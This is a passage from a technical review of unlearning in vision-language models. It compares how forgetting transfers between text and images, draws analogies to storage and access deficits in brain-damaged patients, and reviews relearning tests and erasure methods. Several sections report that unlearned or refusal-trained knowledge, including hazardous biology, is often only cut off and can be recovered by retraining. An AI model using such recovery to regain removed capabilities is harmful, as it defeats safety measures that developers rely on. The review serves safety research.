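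All four methods showed the same asymmetry, both with full training and with LoRA, which reduces compute by training small added matrices instead of the original weights. On average, the relative fall was smaller on questions in the modality not used in training, by 21.2 percentage points after text training and 12.2 points after image training. Qwen3-VL-32B, a model with four times as many weights, also showed the asymmetry.

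The two NPO copies pass Shallice's crossover test. The copy trained on text does worse on text questions than the copy trained on images (49.8% against 62.9%) and better on image questions (71.0% against 45.2%). The other seven pairs of copies also cross over. With 11,906 questions in each form, the choice of questions is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Something in the model must therefore matter more for one form of question than for the other, but it could be either a store or an access route.

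### How much of the transfer is specific

General damage from text training could account for all of the apparent transfer to images, because the model also lost facts it was supposed to keep. In the same NPO run, accuracy on image questions about other subjects fell from 80.8% to 68.9%. That is a relative fall of 14.7%, slightly more than the 14.0% fall on image questions about the targets.

After image training, by contrast, accuracy on text questions fell by 26.1% for the targets and 15.2% for other subjects, so about 11 points of the forgetting were specific to the targets.

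Across all eight combinations of method and training type, the same subtraction gives a specific part of −10.9 to 3.1 points from text to images, with four negative values. From images to text, the specific part is always positive, ranging from 0.5 points for gradient ascent with full training to 12.4 for the refusal method. The asymmetry that Liu and colleagues report may therefore reflect some specific transfer from images to text and almost none from text to images.

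This subtraction probably removes too much. Liu and colleagues chose the other subjects because they are related to the targets, so some of the damage to them may be forgetting that spread from the targets. For example, a model that forgets facts about one singer might also forget facts about the singer's collaborators. Questions about unrelated subjects would give a better baseline.

### The opposite asymmetry for harmful requests

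*One Modality to Forget Them All* reports on the opposite direction. The researchers applied Chakraborty and colleagues' objective to three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, again training only the language model. The models connect pictures to language differently. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small projection network, InstructBLIP compresses each picture into 32 tokens, and IDEFICS has cross-attention layers spread through the language model.

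The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered without a recognizable refusal, before and after training.

| Model | Trained on text, tested on images | Trained on images, tested on text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.6 → 0.9 | 73.6 → 40.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 96.6 → 4.4 | 95.2 → 3.1 |
| IDEFICS | 92.6 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 31.9 |

After text training, the models failed to refuse at most 7.4% of written requests, and after image training, they failed to refuse at most 0.7% of requests with pictures. Text training carried over to pictures almost completely in all three models, but image training carried over fully to text in InstructBLIP alone. The researchers suggest that InstructBLIP links the two modalities closely because it compresses each picture into 32 tokens.

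They then repeated the image training while allowing only one part of each model to change. These are the percentages left unrefused.

| Model and test | Before | Encoder trained | Connector trained | Language model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, images | 64.1 | 59.9 | 41.3 | 0.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, text | 73.6 | 73.6 | 73.6 | 44.4 |
| InstructBLIP, images | 90.1 | 26.9 | 83.3 | 0.4 |
| InstructBLIP, text | 95.2 | 96.1 | 100.0 | 2.8 |
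| IDEFICS, images | 76.5 | 50.8 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| IDEFICS, text | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.2 |

Training the language model reduced harmful answers to text-only requests, while training the image encoder or the connector did not. The researchers conclude that the harmful behaviour resides in the language model. The two failures are weak evidence for this, because a request without a picture makes little or no use of the image encoder or the connector.

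Training the connector in IDEFICS reduced the share of requests with pictures that the model did not refuse from 76.5% to 3.5%, while the share for text requests stayed at 100%. The language model's weights did not change, so anything stored in them was still there. The training changed only how information from the picture reached the language model. The scores alone therefore do not show that the model had a separate store for pictures and that training destroyed it.

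The figures also vary a lot between runs. Training the language model of IDEFICS on images left 31.9% of text requests unrefused in the main experiment and 4.2% in this one, although the two runs have the same design. With only 72 text requests, the difference is about 20 answers, which is still too many to ignore. If the second run is more typical, the training transfers nearly as well in IDEFICS as in InstructBLIP, and only LLaVA has a large gap.

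Training the connector together with the language model reduced LLaVA's unrefused text requests further, to 26.4%, but in InstructBLIP it left 91.7% of text requests and 88.5% of requests with pictures unrefused. The training barely worked on InstructBLIP even for text, so this run is no evidence about whether forgetting transfers to requests with pictures. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes the InstructBLIP result as identical to that from training the language model alone.

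### Why the directions disagree

Liu and colleagues mostly suppressed facts, whereas *One Modality to Forget Them All* trained refusals. A refusal might cross modalities easily because it can depend on a general judgement that a request is dangerous. Measurements inside LLaVA fit this idea. After text training, the model refused nearly all harmful requests with pictures, but its internal activity for those requests had hardly changed (a similarity of 0.95, where 1 means no change). The researchers call this a boundary effect, meaning that training moved the line between answering and refusing without changing how the model represents the picture.

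But refusal training doesn't reverse the direction by itself. With full training, Liu and colleagues' refusal method showed the same asymmetry as the other methods: training on text reduced image accuracy by 12.1%, while training on images reduced text accuracy by 24.4%. The breadth of the refusal may matter more. A model that must decline questions about 250 particular subjects has to recognize each of them, whereas one that must decline anything dangerous can apply a single rule to requests it has never seen. An experimenter could test this by training one model to decline every question about a broad harmless topic, such as films, and another to decline questions about a list of particular films, then comparing how much each refusal transfers across modalities.

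The test sets differ too. Liu and colleagues used the same facts in both directions, but the harmful requests came from different collections for text and images, in both training and testing. A difference between directions may therefore reflect the requests as much as the modality. Chakraborty and colleagues had already noticed this problem in their own results. After training on a narrow set of harmful requests with pictures, their model did worse on tests with pictures than it had after text training, and they attributed this to the range of harms in the data.

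The asymmetry in *One Modality to Forget Them All* reverses when the models are tested on different pictures. Most of the pictures used to test the text-trained models came from an existing collection of written requests, so the models had to read words, which is close to what they had done in training. On a second, more varied set of 90 pictures, the same models failed to refuse 69.2% (LLaVA), 57.7% (InstructBLIP) and 64.4% (IDEFICS). For all three, these rates are higher than those for image training tested on text.

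The percentages above count every answer without a standard refusal phrase as harmful, even when LLaVA just repeats the question or says it doesn't understand, as it sometimes does after unlearning. A safety classifier put LLaVA's rate of harmful answers to text requests after image training at 13.9%, compared with 40.3% under the phrase-based count. But the classifier missed about half of the answers that three human raters judged unsafe, and about three quarters of those given after unlearning.

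The two measures can move in opposite directions. The researchers' method trains only the parts of the language model with the most influence on the other modality. In LLaVA, it reduced the rate of answers to text requests flagged by the classifier from 13.9% to 1.4%, but the rate of answers without a refusal phrase rose from 40.3% to 43.1%. For IDEFICS, the classifier flagged only 0.3% of answers to pictures before text training, so that measure could hardly show whether the training's effect transferred to pictures.

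The answer format also affects which kind of unlearning works better. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (2025) found that text-only unlearning did better when models wrote their answers, and that multimodal unlearning did better on classification questions with pictures. A study that used only one of these formats could report either modality as better to train on, depending on the format it used.

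Connectors may explain some of the rest, but three models are too few to show it, since they also differ in their image encoders and training. The asymmetry that Liu and colleagues report for facts is better supported, because they used many paired questions. The evidence for the opposite asymmetry in harmful requests is much weaker, and that asymmetry has more to do with whether a model refuses than with what it knows.

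### Forgetting a face instead of a fact

Even with facts about real people and the same model, unlearning trained on images doesn't always carry over to text. In *PPU-Bench*, Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on facts that models already knew about 500 public figures. One of their methods, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the facts to forget with ordinary training on the facts to keep. They applied it to Qwen3-VL-8B in three settings, using pictures with questions.

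In complete unlearning, the model has to forget everything about some people and keep what it knows about others. In selective unlearning, it has to forget only the sensitive facts about people and keep the other facts about them. In personalized unlearning, the facts to forget vary from person to person. Gradient difference hardly worked in this setting, so Guang and colleagues added a term that makes each target fact less probable than the other facts about the same person. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after unlearning, and the last row shows the results with the added term.

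| Setting | Targets, images | Targets, text | Kept facts, images | Kept facts, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.4 → 14.0 | 60.0 → 62.3 | 62.1 → 62.7 | 62.3 → 64.6 |
| Selective | 65.3 → 34.8 | 60.2 → 31.2 | 59.9 → 64.4 | 62.3 → 65.4 |
| Personalized | 62.5 → 23.5 | 57.5 → 32.3 | 61.2 → 60.6 | 63.1 → 62.8 |

Complete unlearning gives an almost perfect single dissociation. The model lost most of its ability to answer image questions about the targets but none of its ability to answer text questions. Guang and colleagues conclude that it stopped recognizing the faces but kept the facts about them. This easily satisfies the training objective, which doesn't reward the model for recognizing those people.

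Selective unlearning prevents this shortcut, because a model that no longer recognized a face would also fail the harmless questions about that person, and training penalizes such failures. In this setting, the model lost about the same share of its accuracy on both forms of question, 47% on images and 48% on text. Gemma3-12B, a model from another family, showed the same contrast between the two settings. Each comparison used the same model and unlearning method, so the difference in transfer can't come from how the model stored the facts beforehand, and arose because the choice of facts to keep changed which part of the model unlearning damaged.

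The selective result could also mean that the model learned to fail sensitive kinds of question about anyone, since the facts it had to keep were all of other kinds. Personalized unlearning makes this less likely, because one person may want a fact removed that another wants kept. In that setting, text accuracy still fell by 44% on the targets but barely changed on other facts about the same people. When the model wrote its own answers, their overlap with the correct answers fell by 67% on images and 68% on text. Some of this could still depend on the kind of fact, since language models chose what each person would want removed, and these choices probably favour embarrassing facts.

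This is the best evidence so far that text and image questions share something specific to a fact. Text answers failed too, which damage to face recognition can't explain, and other facts about the same people survived, which general damage can't explain. But the text and image versions of a question have the same answer and much of the same wording, so training might have taught the model to avoid that answer to that question, whoever it is about. A useful control would be to ask the same question about other people for whom the same answer is correct. If the model gets those wrong too, it has learned to avoid the answer and may still have the fact.

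Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025), in *PULSE*, varied which parts of the model were trained during unlearning. They taught LLaVA-1.5-13B about fictional people and then used gradient ascent to make it forget 50 of them, with both image and text questions in the training data. When they trained the connector and the language model together, image accuracy fell from 78.0% to 9.6% and text accuracy from 76.8% to 35.2%. When they trained only the language model, the scores were 24.8% and 33.2%. The gap between image and text accuracy shrank from 25.6 points to 8.4, mainly because image accuracy fell less when the connector could not change.

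Kawakami and colleagues suggest that unlearning may only break the link between a picture and the knowledge about it. The change in the gap supports this, but the fall in text accuracy is hard to interpret because the model had not forgotten the 50 targets in particular. Its text accuracy on the fictional people it should have remembered fell even further, from 76.8% to 29.2% with the connector included.

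Developers can also produce a selective loss on purpose. *MMUnlearner* (2025) describes a method that aims to remove a concept from a model's visual knowledge while keeping its textual knowledge of the concept. If the method succeeds, the resulting dissociation reflects the method's objective and reveals little about how the original model was organized. In *UMU-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested existing methods on 653 individual profiles and found that uneven forgetting is common even without such an aim.

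### The modality in which a model learned the fact

Nobody knows exactly how a commercial or open model learned where a singer was born. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, controlled how models learned facts about people by inventing 100 of them. They trained copies of Gemma-3-4b to name each person either from pictures or from written descriptions of the person's appearance, then tested the copies on new pictures and descriptions.

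Names transferred better from pictures to descriptions than from descriptions to pictures. In a related experiment that also taught each person's favourite number, copies that learned names from pictures could name 62% to 68% of the people from descriptions, while copies that learned from descriptions could name 35% to 36% from pictures. Both groups named everyone correctly in the modality they had learned from.

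To make a copy of the model forget, Wen and colleagues trained it further with different names for the same people, then measured how often it still gave the original names. They used this workaround because gradient ascent damaged the model too much. They tested four combinations.

| Learned from | Unlearned with | Loss of the original names |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Descriptions | Similar relative falls on both |
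| Pictures | Pictures | Similar relative falls on both |
| Pictures | Descriptions | Large on descriptions, small on pictures |
| Descriptions | Pictures | Larger on pictures, weaker on descriptions |

Forgetting transferred well to the other modality when the researchers unlearned a name in the modality in which the model had learned it, and poorly otherwise. A model that learned a name only from descriptions must use that knowledge to recognize the person in a picture, so overwriting it affects both text and images. Unlearning the name in the other modality may instead add a new association and leave most of the original one in place.

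If this pattern held for ordinary facts, text unlearning should carry over well to images and image unlearning should carry over poorly to text, because models probably learn most biographical facts from text. Complete unlearning in Guang and colleagues' experiment fits the second prediction. But Liu and colleagues' image training carried over better than their text training, which contradicts both predictions. The modality in which a model learned a fact therefore can't be the whole explanation.

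The pattern may not extend to ordinary facts. Wen and colleagues tested the link between a person's appearance and name, so recognizing the person was the whole task. A model asked for a person's birthplace can recognize the person and still fail to give the birthplace. Such questions could in principle separate the access route from the store, but the two are almost the same in an experiment on names.

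### Whether partial transfer favours one arrangement

In most of these experiments, unlearning in one modality also does some damage in the other, but less. The NPO results for Qwen3-VL-8B show why this isn't evidence that a model stores facts partly together and partly apart.

Suppose first that the model has one amodal store and a separate route to it for each form of question. Text training deletes a fraction *s* of the facts from the store and cuts the text route to a fraction *r* of those that remain. Then a fraction 1 − *s* of the original image answers survive, and a fraction (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*) of the text answers. The observed fractions are 71.0/82.6, or 0.860, for images and 49.8/85.1, or 0.585, for text. Solving for the two unknowns gives

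*s* = 0.14 and *r* = 0.32.

So a single store fits the results exactly if text training deleted 14% of the facts and blocked the text route to 32% of the rest. For image training, the same calculation gives 26% of the facts deleted and the image route blocked to 26% of the rest.

The scores fit equally well if the model has a separate store for each modality, and text training deleted 41.5% of the text store and spilled over to delete 14.0% of the image store. They also fit redundant storage, if training removed every usable copy of some facts and left a working copy of others. Each account has enough adjustable numbers to match any two scores of this kind. The scores therefore give little reason to prefer one account over another (the likelihood ratio is close to 1) unless we have independent reasons to expect particular amounts of damage.

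Complete transfer would not prove that there is a shared store either, since a broad refusal or damage to the last layers could also cause it. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, the largest changes were in roughly the last quarter of the layers, whichever modality the researchers trained on. A complete lack of transfer is also ambiguous, as the connector result for IDEFICS shows. Sarwar and colleagues assume in their survey that multimodal models spread knowledge across shared representations. That may be true, but the amount of transfer after unlearning is poor evidence for it.

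Paired questions allow a better test because they show whether the same facts fail in both forms. For simplicity, we can assume the model originally knew every fact in both forms. If there is one store, text training can make an image question fail only by deleting the fact, so the text question must fail too, and about 14% of facts should fail in both forms. If there are separate stores and the damage to each is unrelated, the share should be 0.415 × 0.140, or about 6%.

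The comparison would need a control for difficulty. A model with two separate stores may hold some facts weakly in both, and those facts would tend to fail together even if the damage to each store were unrelated. An experimenter could reduce this problem by comparing facts that the model originally answered with equal confidence in both forms, and by swapping the pictures and names so that some questions about a fact share no wording with the training passages. If the same facts still failed together, a shared store would be more probable than it is from the average scores alone.

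## Whether a lost capability has been erased or only cut off

A person or a model that stops answering a question may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it but be unable to reach it. A developer who wants to remove a hazardous fact needs to know which, because a model may regain access to a fact it still stores. Neuropsychologists have argued about how to tell the two apart since the 1970s.

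### Signs of a damaged store

In 1979, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice proposed that some patients who no longer understand words have lost part of their store of meanings, while others have an intact store that they can't reliably reach. Over the following decade, researchers came to rely on five signs to tell the two apart.

| Sign | Damaged access | Damaged store |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests of one item | Right on some occasions, wrong on others | Wrong every time |
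| Hints and priming | Help a lot | Help little |
| How common the word is | Matters little | Rare words go first |
| General and specific knowledge | No fixed pattern | "Animal" outlasts "camel" |
| More time between questions | Helps | Makes no difference |

The reasoning behind the first two signs is that a patient whose knowledge of camels is gone should fail every question about them, even after hearing the first sounds of the word "camel". If the knowledge is still there, the patient may succeed on a second attempt or with a hint.

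*The semantic storage loss score* measures the second sign. A patient tries to name pictures and hears the first two sounds of the name after each miss. The tester later asks the patient to point to the right picture among others of the same kind. The estimated loss of storage is greater when the patient recovers fewer of the missed items.

*Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* links the two kinds of damage to two disorders. In semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, the neurons that hold knowledge of meanings die. In semantic aphasia, the knowledge survives but patients have trouble controlling its retrieval, so their answers vary from one test to the next and improve with hints. One patient can have both problems. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* describes three patients who failed the same items in different tasks,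 which suggests that their stored knowledge was damaged. They could still name other items, but much less often when the photograph appeared for 20 milliseconds instead of 300, which suggests that access was also impaired.

In 1993, Brenda Rapp and Alfonso Caramazza objected that nobody can interpret these signs without a theory of how access works. They thought the distinction might be useful but found the evidence for it far from compelling. For example, consistent failure points to a damaged store only if damaged access fails at random, and there is no general reason why it should. If an injury destroys the connections that lead from the written word "camel" to its meaning, the patient will fail to understand that word every time, even though the meaning is intact. A patient with a partly damaged store, on the other hand, might sometimes give the right answer.

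Stephen Gotts and David Plaut offered a theory of this kind in 2002. They produced the signs of a damaged store by removing connections from a simulated network. They produced the signs of damaged access by disrupting the chemical signals that normally keep connections between neurons responsive after use. A recently used connection then needed time to recover, which explains why longer pauses help.

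That is a theory of unreliable retrieval, but "access" has another meaning. *Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia* distinguishes poor control over retrieval from blocked entry to the store from one modality, such as spoken words. A vision-language model that fails a question in words but answers it from a picture more closely resembles blocked entry. The five signs are least useful in that case, because blocked entry can cause failures just as consistent as those caused by an empty store.

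### The same items by eye and by ear

Warrington and Shallice (1984), in *Category Specific Semantic Impairments*, used consistency to investigate whether people have one store of meanings or several. They asked JBR and SBY, two patients recovering from a brain infection, to name or describe 40 line drawings. Later the patients heard the names of the same objects and tried to define them. To measure how consistently a patient failed on the same items in two tests, they used a coefficient that ranges from 0, for no relation, to a maximum of 0.71.

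| Tests compared | JBR | SBY |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures, both occasions | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Spoken names, both occasions | Not tested | 0.33 |
| Pictures with spoken names | 0.26 | 0.15, later 0.49 |

JBR tended to fail the same pictures when tested twice, but failing an object's picture did not reliably predict failing to define its name. Warrington and Shallice took the consistency within a modality as a sign of lost knowledge, and the weaker consistency between modalities as a sign that the losses were in separate visual and verbal stores. SBY's second comparison doesn't fit this interpretation well, because the agreement between pictures and names (0.49) was as strong as the agreement between the two picture tests.

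The 1993 objection also applies to this inference. Suppose there is one store, and the infection independently destroyed some of its connections from pictures and some from spoken names. JBR would then consistently fail on one set of items when shown pictures and on a different set when given spoken names. Low overlap between the two sets is therefore evidence against damage to a shared store, but not against an intact shared store with damaged connections from both modalities. The same limit applies to testing whether a vision-language model forgets the same facts in images and in text.

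### Optic aphasia

Patients with optic aphasia can't reliably name objects they see, although they can name them by touch or from a spoken description. *Cognitive deficits associated with optic aphasia* (Rodrigues, Adda and colleagues, 2008) attributes the disorder to damage where the left occipital and temporal lobes meet. The patients do see the objects, and many can mime how to use one they can't name.

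A 2024 case report, *Clinical and structural disconnectome evaluation in a case of optic aphasia*, describes a woman known as AA. She named 12 of 25 everyday objects when she could see but not touch them, and 22 when she handled them out of sight with her left hand. Most of her errors repeated an earlier answer. After correctly naming a pencil sharpener, she called tweezers a pencil sharpener, said a hammer was "used to sharpen the pencils", and called an old telephone token a "pencil sharpener of the past".

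AA could name the objects by touch, so she had not lost their names or the knowledge she needed to retrieve them. A tester who used only pictures might have concluded that she had forgotten what half the objects were called. Her remark about the token suggests that she could see it was out of date, and so understood something of what it was even though she gave the wrong name.

Optic aphasia doesn't settle how many stores of meaning the brain has. Norman Geschwind proposed a single store, which the injury disconnects from vision. Warrington and Shallice cite work by Marie-France Beauvois and colleagues, who took optic aphasia and a similar disorder of touch as evidence for separate visual, verbal and tactile stores. In their view, the visual store may be intact but cut off from the verbal one. On both accounts, the knowledge survives.

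A vision-language model that fails a written question but answers it correctly when it is asked with a picture has the same kind of deficit as AA, with the modalities reversed. The correct answer shows that the fact is still somewhere in the weights. If the model fails both versions, it is harder to tell whether the fact has been erased or only cut off, because there is no correct answer to show that it survived.

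### The relearning test

The signs used with patients need some adapting for models. A model with fixed weights answers the same question the same way every time unless the software adds randomness, so consistency across repeated trials is automatic. An experimenter could vary the wording or the photograph instead. Another test is retraining, which is slow and uncertain in patients but easy to repeat on copies of a network.

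The simplest version measures how quickly an unlearned model learns the facts again. Fast learning suggests that something remained, but it is hard to say how fast is suspicious, because the retraining itself teaches the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by testing different facts from the ones they retrained on. Their procedure has four steps:

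1. Choose facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Unlearn all of them and check that the model now fails.
3. Retrain the model on some of the facts.
4. Test it on the others, which it has not seen since the unlearning.

If the model now gets the others right, it can't have learned them from the retraining, so they must have been in the weights all along.

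The test is an approximation to a strict definition. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, θ the model's original weights and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. Deeb and Roger count the answer as removed only if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true date had been 1949, and the original model had learned that instead, the weights left after unlearning should look no different.

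They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, a text-only language model. In each run they retrained it on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. One set of facts consisted of years, another came from a general knowledge exam, and a third came from a version of the WMDP questions filtered so that one question wouldn't give away another. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for testing, so the model couldn't pass or fail merely by recognising a format.

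They tried three unlearning methods. One was gradient difference. Another, known as RMU, disturbs the model's internal activity on hazardous text and leaves it alone on other text. The third trains the model on wrong answers. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on knowledge the model was supposed to keep fell by no more than 5%. Their measure of success was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

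For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so most of what the model seemed to have forgotten was still there. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. With RMU, Deeb and Roger raised the strength until the model's accuracy on other knowledge dropped to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the forgotten years.

The 88% figure slightly overstates how much of the capability returned, because guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%. That would be 80% of the original model's margin over guessing, so the capability would still be far from erased.

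The results were different for facts that Deeb and Roger had taught the model themselves. They invented people with random birth years, trained the model on them, and then used unlearning methods to remove this information. Retraining mostly recovered the birth years after RMU, but the recovery rate was under 35% after the other two methods. Deeb and Roger also ran the same retraining on a model that had never been trained on the birth years, and it scored at most 31.2%. If the original model scored close to 100%, the models unlearned with the other two methods did about as well as this control.

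They suspect that facts added by brief further training are stored shallowly and are easy to reverse. Many multimodal experiments depend on such facts, including those in which Wen, Kawakami and their colleagues taught models about invented people. Unlearning may therefore look more thorough in those experiments than it would for something a model learned from thousands of web pages.

Later results point the same way. *BLUR* (2025) tested three other unlearning methods by retraining the models on text that ranged from closely related to the forgotten subject to barely relevant. The models' answers became more like the original model's in every case, and more so when the text was more relevant. The models can't have learned the facts from the barely relevant text. But the similarity measure counts overlapping words, and some unlearning methods leave a model writing badly, so part of the gain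 may come from the model returning to its ordinary style.

Researchers have also recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge without any retraining, by changing how they put the question.

### What recovery proves

If facts left out of the retraining come back, and the control shows that a model without them could not have guessed them, then the information was still in the weights. If they don't come back, that is much weaker evidence that the information was erased. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact differently, in a different part of the network, so retraining on some facts would restore those and leave the rest hidden.

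The researchers tested a version of this worry with knowledge they had hidden themselves. They taught a model the random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers, leaving the knowledge there intact, and changed only the second half to make the model unlearn some birthdays and keep the others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to forget and stayed at 82% on the rest. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%, so the test detected the knowledge that had been deliberately cut off. The researchers caution that hiding may work differently when nobody has arranged it.

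An older experiment shows that the test can fail even in a tiny network. *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Plaut, 1992) started from a puzzle about a patient, EE, who had trouble getting from written words to their meanings after a fall. Max Coltheart and Sally Byng retrained EE on 12 words that end in "-ough", using cards with a picture for each meaning, such as a tree drawn on the word "bough". He could read 4 of these words before the training and all 12 afterwards. On 12 similar words that he wasn't taught, he went from 1 to 7. In a second study, with 54 common words that he had misread, his score rose from 44% to 100% on the treated half and from 44% to 85% on the untreated half. The gain on untreated words is surprising because learning what "bough" means doesn't help a reader work out what "cough" means.

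Plaut reproduced it in a network that had learned the meanings of 40 written words. This network had an intermediate layer and "clean-up" units, like the network for concrete and abstract words. He damaged it in one of two places until it read about 20% of the words, then retrained it on half of the 40.

| Connections removed | Untrained words before | Untrained words after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of those from clean-up units to meaning | 20% | 68% |
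| 30% of those from letters to the intermediate layer | 20% | No gain |

The lesion near the letters left the later stages intact, yet the untrained words did not recover. Words with similar spellings don't have similar meanings, so each word's path from its letters needs its own repair. Repairing clean-up for some words does help others, because words with similar meanings need similar clean-up. Recovery therefore depended on how similar the repairs for different words were at the damaged step, not on whether knowledge survived in the later stages.

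This network recovered from damage among the meanings but not from damage on the way in from the spelling. That is a problem for treating fast relearning as a sign of a damaged route. The earlier worked example gave fast relearning a likelihood of 0.70 for a damaged text route and 0.20 for a damaged text store. Those numbers may suit a model that has learned one general rule, such as avoiding a topic, because retraining on a few facts could undo the whole rule. They would be wrong for a model that has lost the separate links from many names to the information stored about them.

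Plaut also found that retraining on words whose meanings are unusual for their category helped the untrained words more than retraining on typical words did. So an experimenter who retrains on poorly chosen facts could miss knowledge that better-chosen ones would bring out.

Recovery after retraining is harder to interpret in a vision-language model. Suppose the model still answers picture questions after text unlearning, and retraining it on some written questions restores its answers to the rest. The surviving picture answers had already shown that the facts were in the weights. Retraining may have restored the old text route, or it may have taught the model to use a separate image store for written questions. A suitable control would be a copy that learned similar facts only from pictures. If that copy needed just as little training to answer written questions it hadn't been trained on,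 fast recovery would not be evidence for a single store.

### An edit that depends on the picture

Some developers want to cut off one route to a piece of knowledge without erasing the knowledge itself. For instance, a person's biography may be public, but a model shouldn't retrieve it from a photograph taken in the street. *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit for this purpose. It targets models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because such a model can leave a name out of its answer but still mention it in its reasoning.

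The researchers first used pictures and text to teach the models about people, most of them fictional. Then they compared a model's internal activity when it was about to reveal a target fact with its activity when it was describing something harmless, such as clothing. The edit acts along the directions in which the two differ most, adjusted to overlap less with behaviour that should stay the same. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the edit has only 81,920 trained numbers, about 0.002% of the number of weights in the model.

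Training lowered the probability of the target fact and of any false fact the model put in its place, and rewarded the model for continuing with a harmless description instead. Every unlearning example paired a picture with a question. Li and colleagues left out text-only questions about the same facts because they wanted the model to keep its answers to them, and in their tests it largely did.

To check how far the edit depended on the picture, they replaced the target's picture with a different picture or a blank one. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's reasoning revealed information about the target that wasn't in the question.

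| Picture shown | Before the edit | After the edit | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 50.28 | 7.39 | 85.3% |
| A different picture | 22.52 | 18.95 | 15.9% |
| Blank | 15.52 | 13.19 | 15.0% |

The edit did not erase the facts from the whole model, since the model still gave them in answer to text questions. It could have cut the route from the picture to the facts, erased something that only picture questions use, or made the model withhold the facts when given a particular picture.

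The "after" column doesn't fit a cut route well, although the last column looks like evidence for one. If the edit had only cut the route from the picture, showing the picture should produce about as much leakage as showing a blank. Before the edit, the target's picture raised leakage by 34.8 points over the blank, but afterwards it lowered leakage to 5.8 points below the blank. This suggests that the picture now triggers the suppression, which requires the model to still distinguish it from other pictures.

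This inference goes further than Li and colleagues do. They call their notion of an association "behavioral rather than mechanistic" and don't claim to have found or erased a pathway. Another possible explanation is that a blank picture is an unusual input and may make the model guess, but that wouldn't explain why a different picture also led to more leakage than the target's own. A relearning test would help. If retraining the model to name some of the people from their pictures also restored its ability to name the others, a general tendency to withhold names would be more likely than the separate loss of each link.

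The 85.3% comes from one model and one set of questions. With LLaVA-1.5-7B on another set, leakage was still 35.28% after the edit, down from 98.94%. The models had also learned most of these facts shortly before the edit, and Deeb and Roger give reason to think this makes unlearning look more robust than it is.

Li and colleagues also measured how often models made unsupported claims, which most unlearning scores miss. A model can stop leaking the right name by giving a wrong one. On the first set of questions, gradient difference cut leakage from 50.28% to 20.90%, but the share of cases with an unsupported claim rose from 36.47% to 57.34%. When shown one invented woman, several of the unlearned models confidently gave her the name of another. Those models could evidently still link a face to a name, but had learned to give the wrong one. When the researchers removed the part of their own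 method that discourages such substitutions, leakage on the second set hardly changed (35.50%), while unsupported claims rose from 21.25% to 59.00%. A low leakage score can therefore result from very different changes inside the model.

### Better evidence of absence

No test of an unlearned model can show that every trace of a fact is gone, because a better test might still find one. The model's training history can provide stronger evidence, because a model that never trained on a fact, and learned nothing else that implies it, has no trace of it to recover.

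For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The filtered models did poorly on questions about these threats and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They were also slow to relearn the removed material, as they should be if the capability was absent rather than cut off. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what models protected after training could withstand.

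Filtering kept the models from storing hazardous facts, but they could still reason with such facts when someone supplied them, for example through a search tool. A filter also has to catch nearly all the hazardous material, and retraining a large model for each new topic is very expensive.

Distillation is a less compute-intensive way to get a model that has never learned the unwanted material. It trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. Sarwar and colleagues describe several multimodal unlearning methods that steer a student towards a safe target in this way. Whether this erases a capability depends on the student's starting weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues trained an ordinary model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. Its answers changed to match, but a little retraining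 brought the old ability back, because the student had started with weights that contained the knowledge.

They then trained a student from random weights on the outputs of an unlearned model. The student learned the behaviour but not the hidden ability, since the teacher's answers no longer expressed it and the student's starting weights didn't contain it. A version that needs less compute adds noise to the weights of a copy of the unlearned model, then trains that copy on the unlearned model's outputs. At its strongest setting, on language and arithmetic tasks, this method resisted retraining as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. Without noise, the old knowledge stays in the copy's weights and is only cut off. Adding more noise moves the result towards erasure, until the student has to relearn everything from the teacher's outputs.

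The remaining approach is to choose in advance where the knowledge will go. In gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, a developer labels some of the training data as hazardous and lets it change only a reserved set of weights. Deleting those weights later should delete what the model learned from that data. Gradient routing closely resembles the design that moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts, except that the separation starts during the original training.

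Igor Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) by removing knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, their method gave a better balance than filtering between forgetting biology and keeping everything else. Restoring the biology also took seven times as many retraining steps as it did after RMU. That difference is large, but RMU's effects are easy to reverse, and retraining on biology will eventually teach biology to any model.

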